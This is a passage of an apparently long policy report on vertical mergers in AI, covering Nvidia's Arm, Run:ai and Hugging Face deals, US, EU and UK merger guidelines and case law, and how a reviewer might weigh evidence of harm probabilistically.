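There was a strong case that Nvidia could use Arm to shut out rivals, because chip makers had built their products and software around Arm's designs. There was also a strong case that it would have an incentive to do so, at least under the refusal formula, because Arm earned a small royalty on each chip, while Nvidia could earn far more if a competitor's customer bought its product instead. Nvidia replied that it would keep Arm's licensing open and invest more in it.

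No court decided the case, so it doesn't prove the merger would have caused harm. It also has no direct counterpart among the current stakes in labs, because nearly every competitor used Arm's designs, while labs can choose from several clouds.

A supplier can develop the same conflict without a merger, as Arm has since done. Bologa reports that the FTC is investigating whether Arm is using its control of processor designs to help it compete in data-centre chips. If a company can enter its customers' market on its own, blocking a takeover may only delay the problem.

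### Nvidia and Run:ai

In December 2024 the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions. Run:ai makes software that divides work among GPUs so that fewer of them sit idle. The Commission thought Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs, and considered whether Nvidia might make its chips work less well with competing software. It cleared the deal because customers had credible alternatives to Run:ai.

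The decision shows why dominance at one level isn't enough to decide a vertical case. Run:ai wasn't important enough for its purchase to give Nvidia much new power over competitors. That reasoning might not apply to a frontier lab, which is harder to replace than scheduling software. The decision was also a prediction, so it isn't evidence of how Nvidia has treated competing software since then.

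Run:ai's turnover was below the EU's usual threshold, and Nvidia went to court to challenge the Commission's power to review the deal. Bologa expected a ruling in December 2026.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face in September 2026. 方 (2026) reported in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that Nvidia would pay $11.9 billion to shareholders and up to $1 billion to keep employees. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million open AI models, which anyone can download, and more than 18 million developers use it.

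The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt competitors. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a Reuters story based on two unnamed people. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

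When 方 wrote at the end of October, the department had not announced a lawsuit or a second request, the formal demand for documents that starts an in-depth review. On 1 December, Bologa still described the department as making inquiries. We can conclude only that officials take the possible harm seriously enough to ask about it.

Nvidia could make models on Hugging Face easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's or Google's. It could do this without removing anything, by putting its own software first in the instructions, testing new models on its chips earlier, or fixing problems with competing chips more slowly. Developers choose chips partly by what works without extra effort, so small differences might matter.

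The incentive to shut out rivals is easier to establish here than in most cases. Hugging Face has annual revenue of about $150 million, and Nvidia agreed to pay around 86 times that. Losing sales at Hugging Face would cost Nvidia very little compared with what it could earn by selling more chips. But Nvidia would also lose much of what it paid for if developers left the platform. It has a reason to keep the platform popular, because people share open models there and those models create demand for GPUs.

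Its ability to harm competitors is less certain. Anyone can copy an open model to another website, and large companies could set up their own sites. But developers go to Hugging Face because other developers are already there, so a new site would have to attract both the people who publish models and the people who use them. The department would need evidence on how many users would move if the service for other chips got worse.

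The effects on frontier labs would be mostly indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their main models through their own services and the clouds, so Nvidia couldn't keep those models from customers by controlling Hugging Face. Companies that publish open models, and chip makers that want their chips to run them, face more risk. If competing chips became less attractive as a result, the labs that rent them might eventually pay more.

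### Would Nvidia use scarce chips as a reward?

The Hugging Face questions are part of a wider investigation into Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍, officials are examining whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip startup. Nvidia had licensed that technology and hired Groq's engineers in a $20 billion deal. Stan reported that the department is also considering whether Nvidia structured that deal to avoid merger review.

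If Nvidia made such offers, it could harm other equipment makers without refusing chips to anyone. A lab might accept unwanted networking equipment to avoid waiting for GPUs. Reviewers therefore have reason to look at how a supplier rations its products as well as whom it supplies. But an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and the published accounts don't show that any customer received such an offer.

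### Signs that supply is still open

Cloud companies supply labs they compete with, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that they are widely refusing to supply rivals. Google, Amazon and SpaceX rent compute to Anthropic even though they have their own models, and Amazon also supplies OpenAI.

These contracts show that suppliers often prefer selling to a competitor over shutting it out. They don't show whether the competitor gets new chips as early, or on terms as good, as the supplier's own lab. The competitors in these contracts are also two of the world's largest buyers of compute, which have more bargaining power than a new lab. The SpaceX contract will be worth watching after early 2027, when it becomes easier to end.

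Labs have also become less dependent on single suppliers since the FTC study. Even OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft is no longer exclusive. A refusal by one supplier is therefore less damaging, as long as the others have spare capacity. In a general shortage, even a lab with several suppliers can be unable to replace the capacity it lost.

New compute providers can enter the market and grow quickly. TechInsights named CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius among the fastest-growing cloud companies, and reported that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years. But CoreWeave's revenue was only about 1.3% of the market at the end of 2025, and Microsoft provided 62% of its 2024 revenue, according to its listing documents. Some of the new capacity therefore went to a company that already ran one of the largest clouds.

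Most of these providers also rely on Nvidia's chips, so they give a lab an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft or Google but not to Nvidia. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are an alternative to Nvidia's, but a lab that uses them may depend more on a cloud company that has its own models.

A smaller lab could be shut out even while OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of suppliers. In 2023 one developer told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. Public figures don't show how long small labs wait today. An authority could demand records of who asked for compute, when they got it and what they paid. It could then check whether, after a cloud company invested in a lab, waiting times grew more for that lab's competitors than for other customers.

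## What do merger rules in the US, EU and UK say about vertical deals?

American, European and British authorities all have to show how a particular vertical merger would harm competition, and the supplier's size alone is not enough. They differ in who makes the final decision and in how much weight they give to savings and to promises to keep supplying rivals.

### The American guidelines since 1968

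Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but has no separate test for vertical ones. The Justice Department and the FTC publish guidelines on how they choose which deals to challenge. Judges often cite these guidelines but don't have to follow them.

The oldest and strictest of these rules dates from 1968, when the US Justice Department announced that it would ordinarily challenge a vertical merger if the supplier made about 10% of sales in its market and the customer about 6% of purchases. By 1984 it had dropped those figures and considered vertical mergers less likely than horizontal ones to cause problems.

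The agencies replaced the 1984 text on vertical mergers only in June 2020, when they jointly published the Vertical Merger Guidelines. Under these, they would examine whether a merged firm could cut off its rivals, raise their costs or misuse their confidential information. They would weigh any harm against the removal of double margins, which they expected would often benefit consumers, but the merging companies had to support that claim with evidence. A draft from January 2020 had included a safe harbour, which the agencies dropped from the final version. Under it, they would probably not have objected to a deal if the merging firms had less than 20% of the market and their input went into less than 20% of that market's sales.

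The FTC withdrew from the 2020 guidelines in September 2021 by three votes to two. The majority rejected the guidelines' reasoning on double margins and objected that they treated savings as a defence that the Clayton Act doesn't contain. The Justice Department kept the guidelines while it reviewed them, so for about two years the two agencies had different policies on the same law. The FTC did not replace the guidelines with a presumption of harm.

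The agencies' July 2023 draft used a "foreclosure share", the share of an input's market that the merged firm would control and could deny to its rivals. A share above 50% would be enough for the agencies to conclude that the merger might substantially lessen competition, unless the companies produced evidence against it. Below 50%, the agencies would look for other warning signs, such as a trend towards vertical integration in the industry.

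A threshold like this leaves out much of what determines whether foreclosure is profitable. A supplier with 60% of a market has no reason to refuse a rival if its own downstream business makes no profit on each sale, as in Bork's case, while a supplier with 40% might have a strong reason if its other customers would buy the freed capacity at the same price.

The final guidelines of December 2023 kept the 50% figure but moved it to a footnote and gave it a smaller role. Above 50%, the agencies generally infer that the firm has, or is close to having, monopoly power over the input. If the input is also important to rivals, they treat this as enough to show that the merged firm could weaken competition by limiting access, but they still have to consider whether it would want to.

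| Text | Market share figure | What the figure meant |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 guidelines | Supplier 10%, customer 6% | The Justice Department would ordinarily sue |
| January 2020 draft | 20% | Below it, a challenge was unlikely |
| June 2020 guidelines | None | – |
| July 2023 draft | 50% | Above it, harm was likely unless the companies showed otherwise |
| December 2023 guidelines | 50%, in a footnote | Above it, the firm probably has the ability to foreclose if the input is important |

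No cloud company would reach 50% of the whole cloud market, since Amazon, the largest, has only about 26%. Nvidia would probably reach 50% in AI chips, even at the low end of Mizuho's 2024 estimate.

### Did the US stop presuming harm?

The 2020 US guidelines, which the agencies were using before December 2023, had no presumption of harm and already gave credit for removing double margins. US policy is often summarized as moving from presuming harm to weighing foreclosure, and an earlier version of Bellucci and Rungi's study similarly described the presumption as softened. That summary fits the five months between the July 2023 draft and the final text, as well as the half-century since 1968, but it misdescribes the 2020 guidelines.

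If we compare only final texts, the guidelines became less favourable to vertical mergers in 2023. The new text added the 50% inference and dropped the discussion of why these mergers often help consumers. Companies can still argue that a deal would remove a double margin, but only under the general rules for savings. The saving must depend on the merger, the companies must be able to verify it, and it must prevent the loss of competition rather than just benefit the merged firm.

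### What changed after 2023

The 2023 guidelines remained in effect after the change of administration. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, confirmed this to staff in February 2025, partly on the grounds that guidelines are less useful to companies and courts if every new administration rewrites them. The Justice Department took the same position.

The agencies became more willing to settle. In December 2025 the FTC allowed Boeing to buy Spirit AeroSystems, which made large aircraft parts for Boeing and its rival Airbus. Boeing had to sell the operations that supplied Airbus, and it had to keep supplying competing makers of military aircraft. A similar settlement would be harder to design for an AI lab, because its work for different customers usually depends on the same models and staff.

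The agencies also lost a source of information. An expanded merger filing form, in use from February 2025, required companies to describe their supply relationships, including significant sales to the other company's competitors. A federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026 because the FTC had not shown that its benefits justified its cost to companies. The ruling doesn't affect the legal test for a merger, but companies report much less about vertical links on the older form. Officials could more easily miss a cloud company's purchase of a small supplier that several labs use than a well-known link such as Anthropic's dependence on Amazon.

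### Who has to prove what in an American court?

In a horizontal case, where the merging companies are competitors, the government can usually start with market shares. If the merger would give the combined company a very large share of a concentrated market, the court presumes harm and the companies have to produce evidence against it. The government must then persuade the court, on all the evidence, that the merger would be harmful.

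In the AT&T and Time Warner case in 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington explained that a vertical merger doesn't immediately change any market share, so the government can't use such a change to presume harm to competition. The government has to begin with specific facts about the industry and the deal. The companies then respond, and the government bears the final burden of proof, as in a horizontal case.

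AT&T owned DirecTV, a satellite television distributor, and Time Warner owned channels including CNN and TNT. The Justice Department argued that Time Warner could demand higher fees from DirecTV's competitors after the merger, because some of their subscribers would move to DirecTV if fee negotiations failed. The economist Carl Shapiro modelled this for the department, using the bargaining logic set out earlier. He estimated that removing double margins would save AT&T's customers $352 million a year, but his model still predicted a small overall increase in pay-television prices, of less than 50 cents per subscriber per month.

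The trial judge rejected the model in 2018, partly because some of its inputs were unreliable. The model also left out Time Warner's offer to let distributors take fee disputes to arbitration for seven years and not to black out the channels during that time. The appeals court upheld the decision. Neither court rejected the bargaining theory in principle, so another authority could use it with better data.

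The FTC had more success against Illumina. Illumina makes DNA sequencing machines, and in 2020 it agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Grail's competitors needed Illumina's machines to develop their own tests. An FTC administrative judge ruled for Illumina, but the commissioners reversed that decision in 2023.

An appeals court agreed in December 2023 that there was enough evidence of Illumina's ability and incentive to foreclose, and upheld the commissioners' rejection of Illumina's claimed savings. But it sent the case back because the commissioners had required Illumina to show that its offer to supply Grail's competitors on fair terms for 12 years would remove the harm completely. The court held that Illumina only had to show that the offer would reduce the harm enough that the merger was no longer likely to lessen competition substantially.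 Illumina chose not to continue the case and separated from Grail in 2024.

In Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, the FTC's main worry was that Microsoft would withhold the game Call of Duty from Sony's PlayStation or offer PlayStation owners a worse version. Robin Lee, who co-wrote the pay-television study by Crawford and colleagues, testified for the FTC. A judge in California refused to stop the deal in July 2023, reasoning that Microsoft would lose large sales by withholding the game from PlayStation and had signed contracts to bring it to Nintendo and several cloud gaming services. The judge also found too little support for Lee's assumption about how many players would switch to Microsoft's Xbox. That assumption plays much the same role as the diversion ratio in the refusal formula. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2025, and the FTC dropped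 the case.

Illumina's rivals had no good alternative to its machines, whereas Sony had many other popular games. That probably explains much of the difference in outcomes, but procedure mattered too. A trial judge weighed the evidence in the AT&T and Microsoft cases. In the Illumina case, the FTC's own commissioners weighed it, and the appeals court asked only whether substantial evidence supported their findings.

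The newer guidelines haven't made vertical cases easy to win. In January 2025 a judge in Texas refused to stop the mattress maker Tempur Sealy from buying Mattress Firm, the largest American mattress retailer. The FTC had argued that competing manufacturers would lose space in Mattress Firm's stores, a form of customer foreclosure.

These cases suggest that a cloud company facing a trial over its purchase of an AI lab would probably offer rival labs long supply contracts before the trial began, and the judge would have to decide how much harm remained. A contract for a fixed amount of compute might not prevent the harm if the advantage lay in getting new chips first. The agency would need evidence of how many customers a lab loses when its chips arrive late.

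### The EU's 2008 guidelines

In the EU, the European Commission decides whether to approve a merger, and the companies can challenge its decision in court. The test is whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition. If it would, the companies can offer changes, and the Commission may prohibit the deal if those aren't adequate, as the Commission explained in *Review merger guidelines* (2026). The EU's highest court held in 2023 that the Commission has to show that harm is more likely than not, after a lower court had required stronger proof.

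The European Commission's guidelines also bind it more tightly than American guidelines bind a judge. Under its draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), the Commission can't depart from the guidelines without justification.

In its 2008 Non-Horizontal Merger Guidelines, the European Commission started from the view that vertical mergers are generally less likely than horizontal ones to harm competition, because they don't remove a direct competitor and offer more scope for savings such as the removal of double margins. It also set a safe harbour, saying it was unlikely to find a problem if the merged firm had less than 30% of each market concerned and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) in each was below 2,000.

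The HHI measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares, so four firms with 25% each give an HHI of 2,500. With the cloud shares given earlier for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google contribute 26² + 20² + 16² = 1,332. If no other company has more than 5%, the rest of the market adds at most 190.

Amazon would therefore meet both conditions on the cloud side if it bought Anthropic. But Anthropic's share of the market for AI models would also have to be below 30%, and the Commission might define a narrower market for AI compute where Amazon's share was higher. Nvidia would almost certainly be outside the safe harbour in AI chips.

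### One text for every merger

The Commission published a draft on 30 April 2026 that combined the horizontal and non-horizontal guidelines and grouped mergers by the kind of harm they might cause. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* (2026) sets out how the draft replaced the 30% safe harbour with a single set of tests for all mergers. The Commission would be unlikely to object to a merger that met one of the following conditions, although it could still investigate in special circumstances:

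- The firms' combined market share is below 25%.
- The HHI after the merger is below 1,000.
- The HHI is between 1,000 and 2,000, and the merger raises it by less than 250.
- The combined share is below 50%, and the merger raises the HHI by less than 150.

If any one of the four tests is enough, as Reed Smith's list implies, the draft would in many cases be more generous to vertical mergers than the 2008 text, even though the market share threshold falls from 30% to 25%. A purely vertical merger leaves the HHI unchanged, because the two firms don't sell in the same market, so it could then qualify with a market share of up to 50%. Amazon, with 26% of the cloud market, would fail the first test and pass the last two.

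Most deals between a big cloud company and a frontier lab would be partly horizontal, because the two companies also compete. When two competitors merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. If Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each had 20% of a market, a merger would raise the HHI by 800, far above either limit. If Amazon's Nova had 1% and Claude had 30%, the rise would be only 60.

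Law firms disagreed about what a single text covering all mergers meant for vertical ones. Quinn Emanuel's *Draft EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) objected that treating all mergers together appeared to suggest that non-horizontal mergers raise concerns on average, contrary to the 2008 guidelines. Latham & Watkins' *New Draft EU Merger Guidelines* predicted that non-horizontal mergers would gain the most from the draft's favourable treatment of growth, as long as the companies didn't have significant market power. Both could be right about different deals, since the Commission might be more receptive to a cloud company with a modest market share, while Nvidia would lose the benefit of a general statement that vertical mergers are usually harmless.

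### More ways to object, and more ways to defend

Houthoff counted eight theories of harm in the draft, several of which had previously appeared only in the Commission's decisions. One is entrenchment, in which a dominant firm buys something that makes its position harder to challenge. Entrenchment doesn't require foreclosure. If Nvidia bought a lab, for example, the Commission could ask whether the lab's software and data would strengthen Nvidia's position in chips, even if every rival lab could still buy GPUs.

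The Commission developed this theory when it stopped Booking from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), the theory remains controversial, partly because the Commission didn't seem to set a clear limit on it in that case. Booking's appeal was still before the EU's General Court in May 2026, and Cleary Gottlieb expected the judgment to clarify when the Commission can use the theory.

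Reed Smith also pointed out that the draft explicitly treated diagonal mergers, like the one Deutsche Börse attempted, as a possible source of foreclosure. The Commission could also consider a merger's effect on workers with few other employers to choose from, possibly including AI researchers with rare skills.

The draft also gave companies more arguments to defend their mergers. Under EU law, the Commission could already approve a harmful merger if its benefits outweighed the harm, but Cleary Gottlieb reported that the Commission had never done so. The draft encouraged companies to present a "theory of benefit" early in the review. It distinguished direct benefits, such as lower costs, from dynamic ones, which make a company more able or willing to invest and innovate. Reed Smith's examples of dynamic benefits include combining research assets and giving a company access to finance it couldn't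 otherwise get.

Those examples cover the joint chip design and the funding that a cloud company might offer a lab. But the companies still had to show that the benefit was verifiable, depended on the merger and would reach customers. A cloud company buying Anthropic would struggle to show that the funding depended on the merger, since Anthropic has other sources of money.

Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines, launches public consultation* (2026) quoted the Commission's commitment to assess evidence of harm and benefit "according to the same principles". The firm also questioned whether the Commission could lawfully use industrial policy as a reason to approve a merger that impedes competition, since the underlying EU regulation hasn't changed. The draft partly avoided the problem by defining savings broadly, and the courts may eventually have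 to decide whether that is acceptable.

The other new defence was the "innovation shield", a safe harbour for purchases of small innovative companies and research projects. As Ashurst described it, a deal would qualify if the companies had no horizontal or vertical overlap. If they did overlap, their market shares would have to be below certain limits and enough competition in innovation would have to remain. The shield is more relevant to the start-ups that cloud and chip companies buy than to a frontier lab with billions in revenue, which is not a small innovative company.

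### The final EU text

The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 7 December 2026, but deals notified before they take effect in January 2027 still fall under the 2008 text. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) confirms that the final version includes the innovation shield, updated guidance on foreclosure and detailed guidance on savings, including those that take longer to appear. Its list of the main elements gives no market shares, so 25% and 50% are best treated as draft figures.

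The shield may have become narrower since the draft. According to *EU rewrites merger rules to build global corporate champions* (Oren, 2026), it doesn't cover purchases by large digital platforms, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In the draft, as Cleary Gottlieb described it, platforms that the EU designates as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act couldn't use a more lenient version of the shield for start-ups, but they weren't necessarily barred from the rest of it. Oren doesn't name Nvidia, but its share of the chip market could still disqualify it if it wanted to buy a customer or supplier.

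The new text will change little for most mergers. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission had approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed over the past ten years, and 95% without conditions. The largest AI deals would be among the few where the wording could matter.

### The UK since 2021

The CMA's current Merger Assessment Guidelines, from March 2021, set no market share threshold for clearing a vertical merger or presuming it harmful. The CMA applies the same test of ability, incentive and effect as the Commission.

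The CMA must meet a higher standard of proof as a case proceeds. To open an in-depth investigation, it needs only a realistic prospect of harm, which can be a likelihood well below 50%. To prohibit the merger, it must find harm more likely than not. Companies can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews whether the CMA acted lawfully but doesn't rehear the whole case.

The CMA has used these rules against large technology companies. In 2021 it ordered Facebook's owner, Meta, to sell Giphy, a library of short animated images that competing social networks also used. One of its reasons was that Meta could cut off those networks' access to Giphy or demand more of their users' data in return for it. Meta appealed and won only on a procedural point. After a second CMA decision, it sold Giphy in 2023.

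The European Commission and the CMA disagreed about the same kind of promise when Microsoft bought Activision. The Commission approved the deal in May 2023, after Microsoft agreed to let European players stream Activision's games on any cloud gaming service for ten years. The CMA had blocked it in April because it thought that such promises couldn't be written to cover every way a young market might develop, and that someone would have to keep checking whether Microsoft complied. In October the CMA approved a revised deal, which gave the games company Ubisoft the cloud streaming rights outside the European Economic Area, including in the UK.

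The CMA's objection would apply at least as strongly to AI. A promise made in 2023 to supply rival labs with a particular GPU would be of little use to them now. However, the CMA has since become more open to promises about future behaviour and consulted in 2025 on accepting them more often. It also takes into account savings that strengthen competition if they depend on the merger, benefit UK customers, and are timely, likely and large enough to prevent the harm. As in the US and the EU, the companies have to provide the evidence.

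| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 2023 guidelines, which the agencies kept in February 2025 | 2008 guidelines; new ones for mergers notified after 1 January 2027 | 2021 guidelines |
| Market share threshold for vertical mergers | Above 50% of an important input, the agencies infer an ability to foreclose | 2008: problems unlikely below 30% if the HHI is under 2,000. April 2026 draft: 25%, or up to 50% if the HHI barely changes | None |
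| Who decides | A court, or the FTC's commissioners subject to appeal | The Commission, subject to appeal | The CMA, subject to appeal |
| What the authority must prove | Likely harm, from facts specific to the deal | Harm is more likely than not | A realistic prospect of harm at first; more likely than not after an in-depth review |
| Savings, including double margins | Companies must prove them; the 2020 text was more favourable | Companies must prove them; they had never rescued a harmful deal by May 2026, but the new text gives them more room | Companies must prove them; they must be large enough to prevent the harm |
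| Promises to supply rivals | Courts consider them when deciding whether the merger is illegal | The Commission can make them a condition of approval; the draft gave little weight to ordinary contracts | The CMA was sceptical in 2023 and has since become more open to them |

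## How much should the markup evidence count in a merger review?

The fall in markups after European takeovers can help a reviewer decide how suspicious to be of a vertical merger before looking at the details, but it can't show whether a particular merger is harmful. For a deal between a cloud or chip company and a frontier lab, it should barely change even that initial suspicion, because the takeovers in the study were so different.

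Economists and lawyers disagree about what the starting point of a merger review should be. The choice matters because a review nearly always ends with some doubt about what the merger will do.

### Three places to start

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, argued in its 2026 comments on the EU's draft guidelines that authorities should assume vertical mergers usually help customers. It called vertical integration "on average neutral-to-procompetitive". Its best argument is that a merger between competitors automatically removes a competitor, whereas a vertical merger harms rivals only if the merged firm later chooses to treat them worse, which may not be profitable. The benefit of removing a double margin often requires no such choice.

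Cooper, Froeb and colleagues (2005) gave a statistical version of the argument in *Vertical Antitrust Policy as a Problem of Inference*. Foreclosure usually requires a supplier with market power, but such a supplier also charges the kind of margin that a merger can remove. Evidence of market power therefore fits a helpful merger about as well as a harmful one, and should change reviewers' initial beliefs little. Cooper and colleagues would base those beliefs on past studies. Most of the studies they reviewed found benefits, so they would require strong evidence to block a vertical deal.

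In *Comment on Cooper et al.'s "Vertical Restrictions and Antitrust Policy"*, the economist F. M. Scherer objected that this approach lumps together very different experiences, many of them irrelevant to the case at hand. Winter (2005) was struck that the facts of a case would "hardly budge" the starting belief. In AI, at least, some facts should change that belief, such as whether a contract has already removed the double margin and how many of a rival lab's customers would switch to the merging lab.

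The second view is that authorities should judge each deal without assuming anything. Lafontaine and Slade's support for it in *Presumptions in Vertical Mergers* (2021) is important because supporters of the first view, including ICLE, often cite their favourable 2007 survey. They stood by the survey's conclusion but explained that most of the survey was about why firms integrate, often in industries competitive enough that authorities rarely worry about them.

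In 2021 Lafontaine and Slade looked for studies of actual vertical mergers and break-ups in industries that might cause concern, and found 12. Four suggested that vertical integration benefited consumers overall, one that it harmed them, and seven that it made little net difference. Three of the 12 measured only share prices, and two others examined forced break-ups. Of the other seven, none showed a benefit, one showed harm and six were neutral. Lafontaine and Slade concluded that the evidence couldn't support a presumption in either direction.

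Beck and Scott Morton reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (2020). Of 17 newer studies, 11 found some harm and nine found some benefit, so at least three found both. They also warned that merger policy affects which mergers researchers can study. If the law deters the worst deals, the mergers that still happen will look fairly harmless, but that doesn't mean authorities could safely relax it. The CMA moved towards this view in 2021, when, as Oxera noted, its new guidelines stopped describing vertical mergers as "generally benign".

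The third view is that authorities should presume harm under certain conditions. Baker, Rose and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Edge*, a group that included Salop and Scott Morton, proposed seven such presumptions for concentrated markets. Two of them are especially relevant to AI:

- The input foreclosure presumption would apply if the supplier sold a critical input to its new partner's competitors, and cutting them off would send much of their business to the partner.
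- The dominant platform presumption would apply if a dominant platform bought a company that was likely to become its competitor, or one that competed with it in an adjacent market.

The companies could rebut either presumption with evidence that harm was unlikely. The argument for such presumptions is that authorities mostly investigate vertical mergers in markets with few competitors and high barriers to entry, so an average over all industries is a poor guide to the deals they review. Rose (2023) told the US Senate that concerns are greatest where one of the firms dominates its stage of the supply chain.

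Scott Morton can consistently support the second and third views, since the evidence on vertical mergers as a whole may be mixed even if some kinds are dangerous. But Lafontaine and Slade would want proof that the proposed conditions lead to harm. They pointed to a 2017 study of horizontal mergers by the economist John Kwoka, in which 86% of American mergers above the official concentration thresholds had led to higher prices. Nobody has a comparable figure for vertical mergers.

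### From an average to a probability

A reviewer wants to know how likely a merger is to cause harm, but can't work that out from an average effect. Suppose 95 out of 100 takeovers lower the target's markup by 1% and the other five raise it by 5%. The average is a fall of 0.7%, the same as if all 100 had lowered it by 0.7%. The chance of a higher markup is 5% in the first case and zero in the second.

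A lower markup or price can also come with a worse product. Lafontaine and Slade described a study of the cable company Time Warner's merger with Turner Broadcasting, which owned television channels. Subscription prices fell afterwards, but Time Warner included more of its own channels in its packages, and the number of subscriptions didn't rise. Customers apparently preferred the old packages, so they benefited little from the lower price.

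Past mergers can still suggest a starting probability, which the reviewer then revises as evidence comes in. Salop (2017), in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, set out the standard rule for doing this, known as Bayes' rule:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, so a 10% chance of harm means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the deal is harmful, divided by the chance of seeing it if the deal is harmless. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

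### An illustrative example

As an invented example, suppose that allowing a harmful deal costs customers three times as much as blocking a harmless one. If the chance of harm is p, the expected cost is 3p for allowing the deal and 1 − p for blocking it. Blocking is better when 3p is larger than 1 − p, which means when p is above 25%.

Suppose the reviewer finds an internal plan to give rival labs new chips later, and such a plan is four times as likely to turn up if the deal is harmful as if it is harmless. If the starting chance of harm is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. The evidence raises them to 4 to 9, a chance of 4/13, or 31%. If the starting chance is 5%, the same evidence raises it to only 17%.

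| Starting chance of harm | Chance after the evidence | Better choice | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 25% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | Allow | 6.3 | 19 |
| 10% | 31% | Block | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 50% | Block | 1.3 | 4 |

Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same document and reach opposite decisions. The decision changes at a starting chance of about 7.7%, so the markup study would matter here if it justified lowering the starting chance from 10% to 5%.

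To justify that, the study's result would have to be about twice as likely if deals between clouds and labs are harmless as if they are harmful. But the study covers nearly 2,000 takeovers of mostly small manufacturers, and its average would have been about the same in either case. It does provide a little evidence about vertical mergers in general, so a reviewer might reasonably lower the chance of harm from 10% to 9%. The internal plan would then raise that chance to 28%, and blocking would still be the better choice.

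The 25% threshold comes from the assumed costs, not from the law. To prohibit a merger, the European Commission and the CMA must find harm more likely than not. A 31% probability of harm would be too low for that, though it could justify an in-depth investigation in the UK.

### Which mistake costs more?

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that nobody had systematically measured the relative cost of the two mistakes. How authorities weigh them still has large effects. In *A Comparative Study of United States and European Union Approaches* (2012), Cooper, Froeb and colleagues argued that American and European authorities could hold the same beliefs about vertical practices and still treat them differently because they weigh the mistakes differently.

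ICLE considers wrongly blocked deals especially harmful in fast-moving markets, partly because nobody can observe the investments that never happened. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, argued that such arguments often rely on mistaken assumptions that bias a neutral method against intervention. Outsiders also struggle to tell which deals an authority should have stopped, because merger investigations are confidential (Salop 2019).

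Two questions from Salop's 2017 article are more useful than a general rule: whether new competitors can enter easily, and whether the companies can get most of the deal's benefits another way. If entry is easy, new competitors will soon limit the damage from a harmful deal. If the benefits are available another way, blocking the deal does less harm. Building a frontier lab takes enormous amounts of money and compute, and labs already get many of the benefits of a takeover through contracts and loans. Both facts suggest that wrongly allowing a takeover of a leading lab would do more harm than wrongly blocking it, but they don't establish whether the ratio of those harms is three or some other number.

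### What should move the starting point?

A finding should change a review's starting point if it comes from similar deals or tests a mechanism that would also operate in the deal under review. Most research on other industries only partly meets this standard.

| Finding | Effect on the starting point for an AI deal |
|---|---|
| Average fall in markups after European takeovers | Almost none, because the targets were small and the study didn't follow rivals |
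| Larger fall where the two industries trade more | Slightly lower suspicion of a takeover, if the lab pays its buyer for each extra unit of compute |
| Fall in markups in high-tech manufacturing | None, because 143 takeovers gave too imprecise an estimate |
| More broken supply links after a supplier merges with a buyer's competitor | A higher chance that rivals lose supply, but not necessarily that customers pay more |
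| Mixed price changes in soft drinks and pay television | Little change overall, but more suspicion if the merged firm would also sell rivals' products |
| No documented foreclosure in AI partnerships so far | Slightly lower suspicion at most |

The first two rows apply only to takeovers. A non-voting stake lowers prices much less, so a reviewer shouldn't credit it with savings measured after a change of control.

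ICLE gives the last row much more weight. It argued that the FTC staff study and the CMA's decisions had identified theoretical concerns but no concrete evidence of harm. Lafontaine and Slade distinguish between finding no effect despite plenty of data and having too little data to find one. AI partnerships belong to the second group, since neither FTC staff nor the CMA measured their effect on competition. ICLE also reasoned that a company that has just paid to strengthen a partner normally wants it to succeed. That's true, but the partner's rivals might worry for the same reason.

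ICLE warned against relying on high markups as evidence of weak competition, because markup estimates depend on how researchers treat intangible assets and fixed costs. The same caution should apply to using a fall in markups as evidence in favor of a merger.

A reviewer also has to avoid counting a fact twice. If they start at 20% instead of 10% because Nvidia has a large share of the chip market, they can't raise the probability again by treating that share as evidence from the case.

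### What should a reviewer ask for?

The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle a case. Reviewers should first request every compute contract between the companies, including side letters. These would show whether there is still a double margin to remove. They also contain the exclusivity and parity terms that affect rivals, and any right to end supply after a change of ownership.

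Reviewers could use the supplier's allocation records to check whether rival labs waited longer for compute after an investment or a similar earlier deal. But a partner lab may get chips sooner because it ordered earlier or signed a longer contract, so the fairest comparison is with customers on similar contracts.

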